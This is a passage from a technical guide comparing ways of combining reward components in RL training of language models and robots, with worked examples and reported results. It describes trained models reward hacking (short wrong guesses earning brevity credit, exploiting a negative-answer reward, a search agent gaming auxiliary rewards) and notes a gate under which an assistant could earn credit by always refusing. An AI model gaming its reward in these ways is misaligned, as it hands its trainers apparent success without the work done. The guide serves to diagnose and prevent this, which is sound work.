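GRPO adds the components and then standardises the total. MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues proposed, reverses the order. Within each prompt's group of responses, it standardises every component separately and then adds the results:

advantage = (r1 − mean1) / σ1 + … + (rK − meanK) / σK

After standardisation, every component has the same spread, whatever its units. Ichihara and colleagues proved that, for K uncorrelated components and very large groups, each component has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two components. Designers don't need to match the scales of their scores, because multiplying a score by 100 before standardisation changes nothing. A weight applied before standardisation has no effect for the same reason, so designers who want unequal weights have to apply them afterwards.

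Liu and colleagues' GDPO applies the weights after standardising each component. It then adds the weighted components and standardises the sum across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates do not grow with the number of components.

The GDPO paper compares the method with GRPO on groups of two responses and two reward components, each scored 0 or 1. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. The values are ±0.71 rather than ±1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. GDPO also gives ±0.71 in the first group, where only one component varies, but it gives ±1.41 in the second, before the batch step.

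This restores the difference between one success and two. It does not help when one response is correct but long and the other is wrong but short, because the standardised scores cancel and each response receives an advantage of zero under both GDPO and GRPO.

### Where standardising helped

In the English-to-Japanese translation experiment, GRPO had raised the Sarashina model's readability score at the expense of quality. MO-GRPO improved both, raising quality from 0.66 to 0.69 and readability from 0.70 to 0.76. Training on quality alone produced a quality score of 0.70, only 0.01 higher than MO-GRPO's. Ichihara and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's 76.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GRPO's.

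Repairing the faulty measure worked nearly as well. In the English-to-Chinese task with Llama, the judge preferred GRPO's translations 33.2% of the time, because most were not in Chinese. After the researchers added the penalty for output in the wrong language, the figure rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

On a third task, a learned helpfulness score, which tends to favour long answers, conflicted with a score for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's helpfulness score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO changed both scores very little, to 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting point as the right result when two important components conflict, though a designer who trained the model to improve it might disagree.

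Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling and averaged the results over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

In mathematics, GDPO's advantage depended on the model. This comparison uses averages over the five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report, with equal weights on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens.

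| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Only the smallest model gained much accuracy over GRPO. GDPO did keep more responses within the limit on all three.

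### Why a common scale does not protect correctness

Li and colleagues found the opposite with MO-GRPO. Under the 200-token brevity reward, pass@4 ended at 15.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 21.7% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 48.1% and 63.4% after training on correctness alone. Responses averaged nine tokens, as they had with the plain sum. MO-GRPO beat the plain sum in six of their eight mathematics and programming settings with these two models, but never by more than about five points.

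For example, suppose correctness and brevity have equal weights, and a group of four responses contains two short, wrong guesses and two long attempts, one of which succeeds.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, short (two of these) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

MO-GRPO gives the correct answer a larger advantage than a guess because correct answers are rarer in this group than short ones. But an attempt can fail, so the incentive to attempt the problem depends on the average advantage of both attempts. That average is −0.42, compared with +0.42 for the guesses, so the update still favours guessing, though less strongly than GRPO's does.

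Other numbers give the same result. Suppose a share g of a large group are guesses, the rest are attempts that succeed with probability ρ, and no response earns both components. The average advantage of a guess exceeds that of an attempt by

1/σA − ρ/σP

where σA is the standard deviation of brevity and σP that of correctness. This is positive if σP² is greater than ρ²σA², and the difference between those two quantities is ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − g). As long as some attempts succeed and some fail, the guess keeps its lead. A common scale treats the components as equally important, and equal importance is what made guessing attractive in the first place.

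Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when priorities differ or some scores are less reliable, and they suggest adding weights after standardisation. In the group of four, a correctness weight more than 1.73 times the brevity weight would favour the attempts. Applying weights at this stage also avoids the cancellation that can make a small weight ineffective under GRPO. When one short response is the only success in its group, GDPO multiplies its advantage by the brevity weight, and the later batch step rescales all groups alike. Li and colleagues ran MO-GRPO only with equal weights, so their results do not rule out using it with unequal ones.

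The translation task was easier to fix because its two scores were graded and the models could already translate, so quality usually varied within a group. In the mathematics runs, every response in a group often scored zero for correctness. Standardising those scores leaves them at zero, while brevity still contributes at full strength.

Standardising can also amplify a component the model has nearly mastered. Suppose half of a group of sixteen responses are correct, and only one, which is correct, exceeds the length limit. Its advantage is −0.9 under GRPO. When the components are standardised separately, its length score contributes −3.9 and its correctness score +1, for a total of −2.9. Separate standardising therefore discourages a long, correct response much more strongly when nearly all the others are short.

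### Weighting components by their variability

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, propose nearly the opposite adjustment. Their method standardises each component and then gives more weight to the ones that vary more within the group:

new weight of component k = wk σk / (w1 σ1 + … + wK σK)

They describe this as favouring components with a stronger learning signal. But multiplying by σk undoes the earlier division by σk, as the algebra in their proofs makes clear. What remains is

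advantage = (R − group mean of R) / (w1 σ1 + … + wK σK)

where R is the ordinary weighted sum. GRPO has the same numerator and divides it by the standard deviation of R. Within a group, DVAO therefore ranks responses exactly as fixed weights do. In the group of four, it gives the correct answer and both guesses 0.27 and the failed attempt −0.80, which are GRPO's advantages multiplied by 0.46.

DVAO's denominator equals GRPO's when the reward components rise and fall together. It is larger on prompts where they conflict, so DVAO makes smaller updates there. When only one component varies, the two methods are identical, so a small weight still cancels out.

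Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with equal reward weights on correctness and on staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Within limit, 4B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Within limit, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
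| Plain sum with GRPO | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Components standardised separately | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

DVAO had the highest accuracy of the methods that used both components. On the larger model, it ended five points below training on correctness alone but kept nearly every response within the limit. In tool calling, it raised accuracy by about five points over the plain sum on both models tested and also improved the format. Since DVAO ranks responses within a group as the plain sum does, these gains must come from the size of the updates or from chance. The main results show one trained model per method.

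GDPO's collapse is harder to explain. Its length scores were nearly perfect while its accuracy fell far below the untrained models', which looks like a takeover. The untrained models already met the length limit in over 90% of responses, so separate standardisation may have contributed by reviving a nearly mastered component. That cannot be the whole cause, because separate standardisation without the batch step preserved accuracy. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training occasionally failed when they removed the batch step. But they started from models already trained to reason and filtered out groups whose responses all had the same total reward. GDPO's performance evidently depends on details of the setup that neither experiment isolates.

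### Shifting weight to the component that lags

Yuan and colleagues change the weights according to how each component is progressing. Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each component's scores over recent batches. With m as the average of all the components' means and Δ as the latest change in μ, it calculates three factors at each step:

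- shortfall: S = ln(1 + e^(5(m − μ))), which is large for a component that scores below the others
- volatility: V = 1 + σ/μ, which is large for a component whose scores vary widely relative to their mean
- progress: P = ln(1 + e^(−5Δ)), which is larger for a component that is stagnant or falling than for one that is rising

Each weight is proportional to S × V × P, and the weights are scaled to average 1. The constants here are the default settings.

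Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 90% have the right format, 90% meet the length requirement, and these rates are steady. The weights are then 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 for each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements earns 0.27, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.73. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct answer 1.

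The weights move back towards equality as correctness catches up. At Qwen3-4B-Instruct's benchmark scores after AMRP training, the formula gives weights of 1.29, 0.84 and 0.87, and the wrong answer again earns more than the correct one that fails both other components. If the policy began to drift towards the shortcut, accuracy would fall and the weight on correctness would rise again. AMRP therefore responds only after the drift begins, and its protection depends on reacting before correct answers become too rare to reinforce.

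The table gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average scores on the three mathematics benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier method with simpler rules for adjusting the weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights, double for accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
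| DRBO, favouring low-scoring components | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, favouring improving components | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Only AMRP ended with higher accuracy than the untrained model. Its format compliance was about 24 points lower than with equal fixed weights, but still far above the untrained model's 25.58.

AMRP also had the lowest plain average of any trained model. That average is the equally weighted reward divided by three, so an evaluator who relies on it applies the same trade-offs that rewarded guessing in training. It ranks the model with an accuracy of 37.53 above the one with 60.72. AMRP ranks above equal fixed weights only if accuracy counts for more than 2.1 times as much as each of the other components, and above the better DRBO run only if accuracy counts for more than 5.4 times as much.

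The average probably also counts one event twice, since a response that hits the token limit usually loses both the length and the format score. This would explain why AMRP's format and length scores are almost equal, with both falling from about 93 on the easiest benchmark to about 42 on AIME. A designer whose software must read every answer may still prefer a model with better formatting, but should use the separate scores to decide.

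These results do not show that the weights have to change during training. The only unequal fixed weights in the comparison favoured accuracy by two to one. With those weights, a correct answer that fails everything else earns the same reward as the shortcut. AMRP can favour accuracy by twenty to one early in training, as in the example, but no run kept such a ratio fixed. When Yuan and colleagues started AMRP at two to one and let it adjust the weights from there, accuracy reached 57.39.

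It is also unclear how much each factor contributes. Removing any one lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points. But when a component's running mean rises by 0.01 in a step, its progress factor falls by only about 4%, so removing the progress factor should make little difference in a typical step. Some of the drop in accuracy may be variation between runs.

AMRP helped less when the learning method was already less prone to takeover. Accuracy rose from 52.54 to 57.24 with GDPO and from 54.34 to 57.79 with PPO. When the reward components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, the average gain was about half a point.

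When the models answered questions with citations, AMRP improved both correctness and citation quality over equal fixed weights. The largest change was in Llama-3.1-8B's correctness on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions. It scored 21.67 before training, 14.83 with fixed weights and 65.33 with AMRP. A jump this large is worth checking, because the model may have learned to satisfy the automatic evaluator that produced the scores instead of giving better answers.

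### When the lagging component should not catch up

AMRP's formula responds to a low score in the same way whatever the cause. The method was designed for neglected components, but a low-scoring component may also be impossible to improve, mostly noise, or low for a good reason.

Suppose a reward has three components. Responses earn two of them 90% of the time and the third only 1% of the time, and training cannot raise that 1%. AMRP then gives the third component 98% of the total weight. GRPO limits the damage because it standardises rewards within each group. When no response in a group earns the third component, GRPO still scales any differences in the other two to full strength. When a response does earn it, luck largely determines the update.

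Noise does more harm. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a faulty grader randomly awards the component with a mean of 20%. If the components are uncorrelated, the format score's correlation with the advantage falls from 0.51 under equal weights to 0.04 under AMRP's weights. The model would learn almost nothing about format because the optimiser would respond mostly to random awards. Yuan and colleagues caution that adaptive weighting includes no check that a reward is valid. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that DVAO can favour a component that varies widely only because it is noisy. They add that its estimates may be unreliable in groups of four or fewer.

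The negative-answer reward that Li and colleagues used should stay low, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. If a model trained on this reward and a correctness reward solved 30% of the problems and gave negative answers 5% of the time, AMRP would classify the negative-answer reward as lagging and give it about five times the weight of correctness. Nobody has run this test, but the formula would push the model towards the exploit.

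Yuan and colleagues let the designer multiply each adaptive weight by a fixed priority. Doubling the priority of accuracy gave a result of 60.19, no better than leaving it unchanged, so in their task the adaptive rule already favoured the right component. For the negative-answer reward, the designer would need a priority of more than five to one just to make correctness count equally, and that ratio would change as the scores changed.

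## Does changing the form of the reward work better than changing its weights?

Adaptive weights still leave the components in a sum, so a wrong answer can still earn the reward for brevity. A designer can instead change the form of the reward by crediting brevity only in right answers, crediting only responses that satisfy every component, or setting a minimum for one component. A designer can also leave the reward alone and give the task priority when calculating each update.

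### Crediting the auxiliary component only on success

*Gating* makes the auxiliary reward depend on the primary one. Li and colleagues propose the rule

reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary component adds to a success. When both components are scored 0 or 1, the rule has four possible values. The table compares them with the plain average and with the minimum rule, which returns the lower of the two scores.

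| Response earns | Plain average | Gate | Gate at λ = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| auxiliary only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| primary only | 0.5 | 1/(1 + λ) | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the gate gives the same rewards as the plain average, except that a response that earns only the auxiliary component gets 0 instead of 0.5.

In the two-component model, a guess now earns η on average and a serious attempt earns η + (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). The attempt therefore earns more on average whenever it has some chance of success (ρ above 0) and the two components don't always occur together (η below 1). Li and colleagues prove that under these conditions GRPO's average update drives the probability of the attempt towards 1, for any positive λ and any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof works because a response that earns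 only the auxiliary component has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive.

In the worked case with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the attempt reached 99% after 395 updates under the gate. Under the plain sum, the guess took 10,235 updates to reach 99%. The gate can also be very slow, taking 1.2 million updates when ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and the policy began with 50% guesses and 20% attempts.

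A gate can also make a behaviour optimal when no choice of weights would. In the invented example where walking scores 0.45 on both speed and saved energy, either standing or sprinting always had a higher weighted sum than walking. If a gate multiplies the reward for saved energy by speed, standing earns 0, sprinting earns 1/(1 + λ), and walking earns 0.45 × (1 + 0.45λ)/(1 + λ). Walking earns the most once λ exceeds about 2.7. The gate also helps early in training, because any forward movement earns more than standing still.

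### Gating compared with reweighting

The mathematics experiments allow a direct comparison. The table gives pass@4. The Lagrangian column, explained below, is a form of constrained training.

| Model and auxiliary component | Correctness only | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Gate, λ = 1 | Minimum | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, under 200 tokens | 48.1% | 20.2% | 45.3% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
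| Qwen3-4B, under 200 tokens | 63.4% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 48.1% | 4.0% | 49.4% | 38.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 63.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Only the gate avoided a large loss of accuracy in all four settings. With the brevity reward, responses were 44% shorter on Qwen3-4B and 33% shorter on Qwen3-1.7B than after correctness-only training.

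The gated policies score higher on the weighted sum than policies trained directly on it. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the policy trained with the gate averages 0.46 on Qwen3-4B, while the policy trained on that sum averages 0.28. On Qwen3-1.7B the averages are 0.31 and 0.24. A designer whose values really are 0.9 and 0.1 would therefore have done better to train with the gate. Even if the gate expresses a different preference, its benefit here came at least partly from steering training away from the guess.

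The two rows for negative answers are weaker evidence. Right answers are rarely negative, so on most problems the gate reduces to a reward for correctness alone, and the results should be similar to those of the correctness-only runs.

In programming, gating also fixed the speed test, which had favoured wrong programs by timing them only on smaller inputs. Under the gate, speed counts only for programs that pass every test, including the one with the large input. With the 60-millisecond reward, pass@4 was 35.5% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 32.5% for correctness alone, and 59.5% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 59.3%. The share of samples that were both correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5% on the larger model, but not on the smaller one (9.9%, against 10.3%).

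The gate also worked with three components. When the reward combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, the two gated models answered 25.5% and 45.2% of problems correctly in a single attempt, while both scored below 2% when trained on the plain sum.

### What the gate still gives away

Gating doesn't guarantee the accuracy that correctness-only training would reach. In the two-component model, a guess and an attempt are equally likely to earn both components, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where writing less makes success less likely. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem 60% of the time and short reasoning 35% of the time. At λ = 1 the long response earns 0.30 on average and the short one 0.35, so the less accurate behaviour earns more. At λ = 0.25 the long response earns 0.48, which is more than the short one earns. The theorem allows any positive λ, so the designer still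 has to choose one.

This loss of accuracy is clearest in the Llama models. Training on correctness alone brought both to 76.6% single-attempt accuracy. With a gated reward for staying under 128 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 65.7% and Llama-3.1-8B at 62.7%. The larger model did hardly better with the gate than with the plain sum, where its run happened to find brief reasoning and ended between 55% and 62%. The gate reduced accuracy less on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 66.3%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone and 57.9% for the sum.

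A gate also shortens wrong answers, although it gives no reward for them. On Qwen3-1.7B, 54% of the wrong answers after gated training had fewer than 200 tokens, compared with about 10% after correctness-only training. The model finishes each answer before it is graded, so training that rewards short correct answers also makes wrong answers shorter. This does no harm on problems the model could not have solved anyway, but on other problems, some of the short wrong answers might have been correct if the model had continued working.

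### The same rule with longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of gate when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, giving a length reward only to correct answers. Their total reward, correctness plus λ times the length reward, equals Li and colleagues' gated reward multiplied by 1 + λ. GRPO's standardisation removes that multiplier, so both groups in effect used the same reward rule, though in very different conditions.

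Under GDPO, conditioning the length reward raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, but training still removed most of the over-long responses seen in the untrained model. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain amounts to fewer than two of them.

Averages over the five benchmarks give a more modest picture.

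| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 70.3% | 4.9% |

With GRPO, the gate relaxed the length limit without raising average accuracy. The ordinary sum had not collapsed in this setting, so the gate had no large loss to prevent. The training curves do show the intended effect. Under the ordinary reward, the smaller DeepSeek model's correctness dropped early in training as it learned to stay within the limit, while under the conditioned reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

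When the primary component is graded, the designer also has to choose how high its score must be before the auxiliary component counts. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give, the auxiliary component is added once the primary score reaches a threshold. Above that threshold, the reward is an ordinary sum again. If a program needs to pass only 80% of its tests to receive a length reward of 1, a short program that passes 80% receives 1.8, while a long one that passes every test receives 1. In their programming runs, Liu and colleagues required every test to pass.

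### A gate that opens gradually

Verma replaced the search agent's five-component sum with

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding reward − penalties)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0.5 at zero to 0.73 at one. The factor in front of the auxiliary components is 0 for an answer with no overlap with the reference, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. A wholly wrong answer can no longer earn credit for citing its sources.

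GRPO does not need a smooth gate, although the handbook argues that a hard one would make the reward impossible to differentiate. GRPO uses each score only as a number and never differentiates the reward, and training with the hard gates described above worked without trouble. A better reason to use a smooth gate is that it distinguishes between partly right answers, but it also lets auxiliary credit make up for a less accurate answer. For example, a half-right answer whose auxiliary components add up to 1 earns 0.81, while a closer answer with no auxiliary credit earns 0.8.

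Verma credits the gate with ending the reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than the handbook's comparison runs support. One run without the gate "survives but worse / declines", so the gate was not necessary to avoid a breakdown. Another ungated run did break down, but it may also have lacked Clip-Cov, a stabilising method that limits how fast the policy loses variety. The worst comparison run had a constant gate. If that gate ignored F1, the run's reward was just another weighted sum, and the difference between it and the ungated run comes from the weights or from chance.

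In a further run, Verma removed every auxiliary component and trained on F1 alone. The agent began making unnecessary searches, and training collapsed by about step 600. This complicates the advice to protect correctness above all. The handbook describes the results of these runs in words. Its scores for the best gated model also differ, with overall accuracy of 30.8% in one evaluation of 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another.

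### When the primary component cannot carry the gate

A gate makes the whole reward depend on one score, so a fault in that score does more damage. If the answer checker accepts some wrong answers, a response that exploits it also earns the auxiliary reward. Choosing the wrong primary component is worse. If negative answers were the primary component and correctness the auxiliary one, then on 95% of the problems a correct answer would earn nothing. Li and colleagues used short trial runs to choose the primary component, but they caution that this test does not guarantee agreement with what the designer wants.

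If the policy almost never succeeds at the task, a gate prevents a takeover, but the policy learns little. When every response in a group is wrong, all the gated rewards are 0 and the policy doesn't change. The theorem no longer applies at ρ = 0, because guesses and attempts then earn the same reward. In such cases, Verma recommends supervised training on examples, partial credit or easier problems before gating.

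However, the success rate does not have to be high. Qwen3-4B started at only 4.9% on single attempts and still reached 43.8% with the gated brevity reward. But the gate made little difference for Llama-3.2-3B, which started at about 6% on the same hard problems and reached 17.9% with the gate and 17.2% with the plain sum. Training on correctness alone reached only 20.1%, so the gate had little accuracy to preserve.

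Some rewards have no single primary component, for example when an assistant's answers need to be both accurate and safe. If safety earns credit only when the answer is accurate, an accurate but dangerous answer still earns something and a safe refusal earns nothing. If accuracy earns credit only when the answer is safe, the assistant can earn credit every time by refusing. Li and colleagues leave rewards with several primary components to future work.

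### Requiring every component at once

The minimum rule treats the components equally and still gives a guess no credit just for being short. When scores are graded, it can also select balanced behaviour. In the invented example, walking has a minimum score of 0.45, while standing and sprinting both have a minimum of 0.

With scores of 0 or 1, the gate approaches the minimum rule as λ grows without limit, because the credit for a right but long answer, 1/(1 + λ), approaches zero. But when Qwen3-1.7B was trained using the gate with λ = 4, which gave such an answer only a fifth of the full reward, it ended at 25.4% single-attempt accuracy. With the minimum rule, it ended at 12.5%, with nine-token responses.

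GRPO's standardisation probably explains why a small credit is enough. If one response in a group of eight is right but long and the others are wrong, its advantage under the gate is √7, or about 2.65, for every finite λ, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the credit. This cancellation protects the primary component in a gate, although it gives a small auxiliary weight too much influence in a sum. Under the minimum rule, all eight rewards are 0, so the group has no effect.

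Such groups matter most at the start of training. Only 0.3% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and short, so at most 2.4% of groups of eight would contain such a response, while between 7.6% and 15.2% would contain a correct answer of any length. The minimum rule therefore discards most of the early correct answers, and short guesses then earn its reward often enough to become the model's main strategy.

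The minimum rule has another weakness when combined with the reward for negative answers. A response can then earn reward only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Answering with a negative number makes sense on those problems, and no update discourages it on the rest, because every response in the group scores 0. By the end of training, 76% of Qwen3-4B's answers were negative. Qwen3-1.7B did not develop this pattern but learned slowly, presumably because so few problems gave it any reward.

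The minimum rule sometimes works. With the 128-token brevity reward, both Llama models learned to reason within the limit and kept their accuracy between 55% and 62%. They began at 50% and 55% accuracy on their easier problems, so rewarded successes were probably much more common from the start.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

With a constraint, the designer asks training to maximise one component while keeping the average of another above a floor, rather than setting how much of one can make up for a loss in the other. A standard way to do this, the *Lagrangian* method, multiplies the constrained component by a weight that rises during training while the component is below its floor and falls once it is above.

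Li and colleagues adapted this method from *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, by Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). Their reward was correctness + ν × auxiliary, and they required at least 50% of responses to earn the auxiliary component. The weight ν started at 0.5, and after each batch they added 0.05 × (0.5 − the share of responses that earned it).

With the brevity reward, this run ended in nine-token guesses on both smaller Qwen models. The constraint set a floor on brevity, so it did not protect correctness and, early on, strengthened the exploitable component. Only 2.4% of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short, which raises ν by about 0.024 per batch. If the share had stayed that low for 21 batches, brevity would have counted as much as correctness.

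Once most responses were short, ν fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone. The models still did not recover, although correctness-only training from the original model works well. This is direct evidence that correcting the weights after one term has taken over can come too late.

The 50% floor was even less suitable for negative answers. Only 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a model that meets the floor must get at least 45% of them wrong. These runs show that a badly chosen constraint can cause a takeover, but they provide little evidence about a floor on correctness, which Li and colleagues did not test. With the brevity reward, their version also kept accuracy above 60% on both Llama models.

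For robots, Mahankali and colleagues place a constraint on the task reward. As Peri and colleagues describe the method, it trains two policies. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second learns from the task and energy rewards together, and is penalised whenever its task reward falls below that of the first. Training adjusts the strength of the penalty to keep the two policies' task rewards close.

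A robot that stands still would fall far behind the task-only policy, and the growing penalty would make standing still less and less rewarding. The task-only policy sets the minimum performance, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance how well the robot can perform. But if the task-only robot never learns to walk, standing still would satisfy the constraint. Training a second policy also adds computation.

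An optimiser can also meet a constraint on an average by doing well in some episodes and badly in others. Suppose the designer in the invented example requires an average speed score of at least 0.45. A robot that sprints in 45% of its episodes and stands still in the other 55% meets this minimum and saves more energy than the robot that always walks. Similarly, a language model could meet a minimum average correctness by solving the easy problems and guessing on the hard ones. If every episode or every kind of problem matters, the constraint has to apply to each one separately.

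### Giving the task priority in the update

Peri and colleagues keep task reward and energy use separate until they update the policy. Their method, PEGrad, learns one prediction of future task reward and another of future energy use. Each prediction gives a loss, a quantity that training tries to lower. The task loss falls as predicted task reward rises, and the energy loss falls as predicted energy use falls. PEGrad then calculates the *gradient* of each loss, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases the loss most quickly.

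Let gR be the gradient of the task loss and gE that of the energy loss. For a small change d in the parameters,

task loss after the change ≈ task loss before + gR · d

where the dot multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. If gR · d is zero, the change leaves the task loss the same to this approximation. PEGrad therefore subtracts from the energy gradient the part that lies along the task gradient:

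gE⊥ = gE − [(gR · gE) / (gR · gR)] gR

The dot product of gR and gE⊥ is gR · gE − gR · gE = 0, so a step along gE⊥ has no first-order effect on the task. PEGrad then shortens gE⊥ if it is longer than gR, adds it to gR and passes the sum to the training algorithm.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the energy gradient is (−1, 3). The two conflict because reducing the task loss means lowering the first parameter, while reducing the energy loss means raising it. A weighted sum with an energy weight of 1 gives (1, 3), which halves the progress on the task. A weight of 3 gives (−1, 9), which makes the task worse. PEGrad reduces the energy gradient to (0, 3), shortens it to (0, 2) and adds it to the task gradient to get (2, 2). Progress on the task is then the same as without the energy objective.

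Peri and colleagues report that PEGrad reduced energy use by an average of 64%, with comparable task performance, across two simulated benchmarks with four-legged and humanoid robots. They ran three random seeds per setting and measured energy by joint torque. The reduction is relative to a policy with no energy penalty, whose training did little to discourage energy use, so tuned penalties are a more demanding comparison. On four of the six tasks in the first benchmark, PEGrad achieved a better combination of reward and torque than any of the fixed penalty weights they tried. They also transferred policies to a physical Unitree Go2 robot.

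An earlier method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of a gradient only when two gradients oppose each other. Peri and colleagues adapted PCGrad to put the task first. Their version saved energy but lost considerable task reward on the four-legged robot and on the dog's running and trotting tasks. PEGrad always removes the part of the energy gradient that lies along the task gradient, even when that part would have helped the task.

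The guarantee holds only for very small steps. A step of length s also changes the task loss by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with s², and these changes can add up over a long run. Both gradients are also estimated from a batch of experience and learned predictions. Common optimisers such as Adam add further error by rescaling each parameter's step separately, so the energy step can again help or hurt the task.

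The cap on the energy step creates a different problem near the end of training. As the task gradient shrinks towards zero, so does the largest energy step PEGrad allows. Noise probably keeps the estimated task gradient from reaching zero, but its direction then carries little information about the task, so removing that direction from the energy step does little to protect task performance.

Strict priority also rules out trade-offs that a designer might want. An operator may be willing to give up 1% of a robot's speed to halve its energy use, but PEGrad is designed never to make that trade-off. With a constraint, the designer can allow it by setting the floor slightly below the best task performance.

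## How can a designer tell that one component has taken over?

Gates, constraints and priority rules can all fail, so a designer who uses one still has to check the trained policy. The total reward can't serve as that check, because exploiting one component also raises the total. NVIDIA explains in its documentation for Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, that the terms in a reward behave much like a logical "or". A robot rewarded for driving forward and for facing the commanded direction can collect some reward by doing either.

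A high total guarantees little about any one component. Suppose K components each range from 0 to 1 and their plain average is c. The other K − 1 components can contribute at most 1 each, so the remaining one must score at least

Kc − (K − 1).

If three components are each scored from 0 to 1, their average can be 0.75 when correctness is only 0.25, and 0.66 when correctness is 0. With five components, the average can be 0.80 even when correctness is 0. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with equal weights, the average of its three scores on AIME rose from about 20 to about 65 out of 100, while its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

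### Scoring policies that ignore the task

In the easiest test, which requires no training, the designer lists behaviours that avoid the task, such as standing still, falling at once or always giving the same answer, then runs each through the reward code and prints every component. The designer does the same for a competent behaviour, such as an existing controller or a human-written solution, and compares the results. If a task-avoiding behaviour has the higher total, the reward favours avoiding the task. If the competent behaviour scores higher but a task-avoiding one still scores above the untrained policy, training may get stuck on the task-avoiding behaviour.

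A participant ran a test of this kind during a 2019 competition based on OpenSim, a physics simulator for muscle-driven bodies. Entrants had to make a simulated human walk or run at commanded velocities with minimum effort, according to AIcrowd's competition page, *NeurIPS 2019* (2019). In *questions about evaluation set up*, an organiser told luisenp that an entry's score was its mean cumulative reward over several simulations. Any flaw in the reward would therefore affect the ranking too.

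In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, the participant luckeciano warned that a controller could score well without walking, because the positive reward came from staying alive and from the duration of footsteps. In one test, the agent took a single footstep, earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to the penalties for effort and for missing the target velocity. Luckeciano concluded that almost all the possible reward was available at the starting position, and suggested changing at least the weights.

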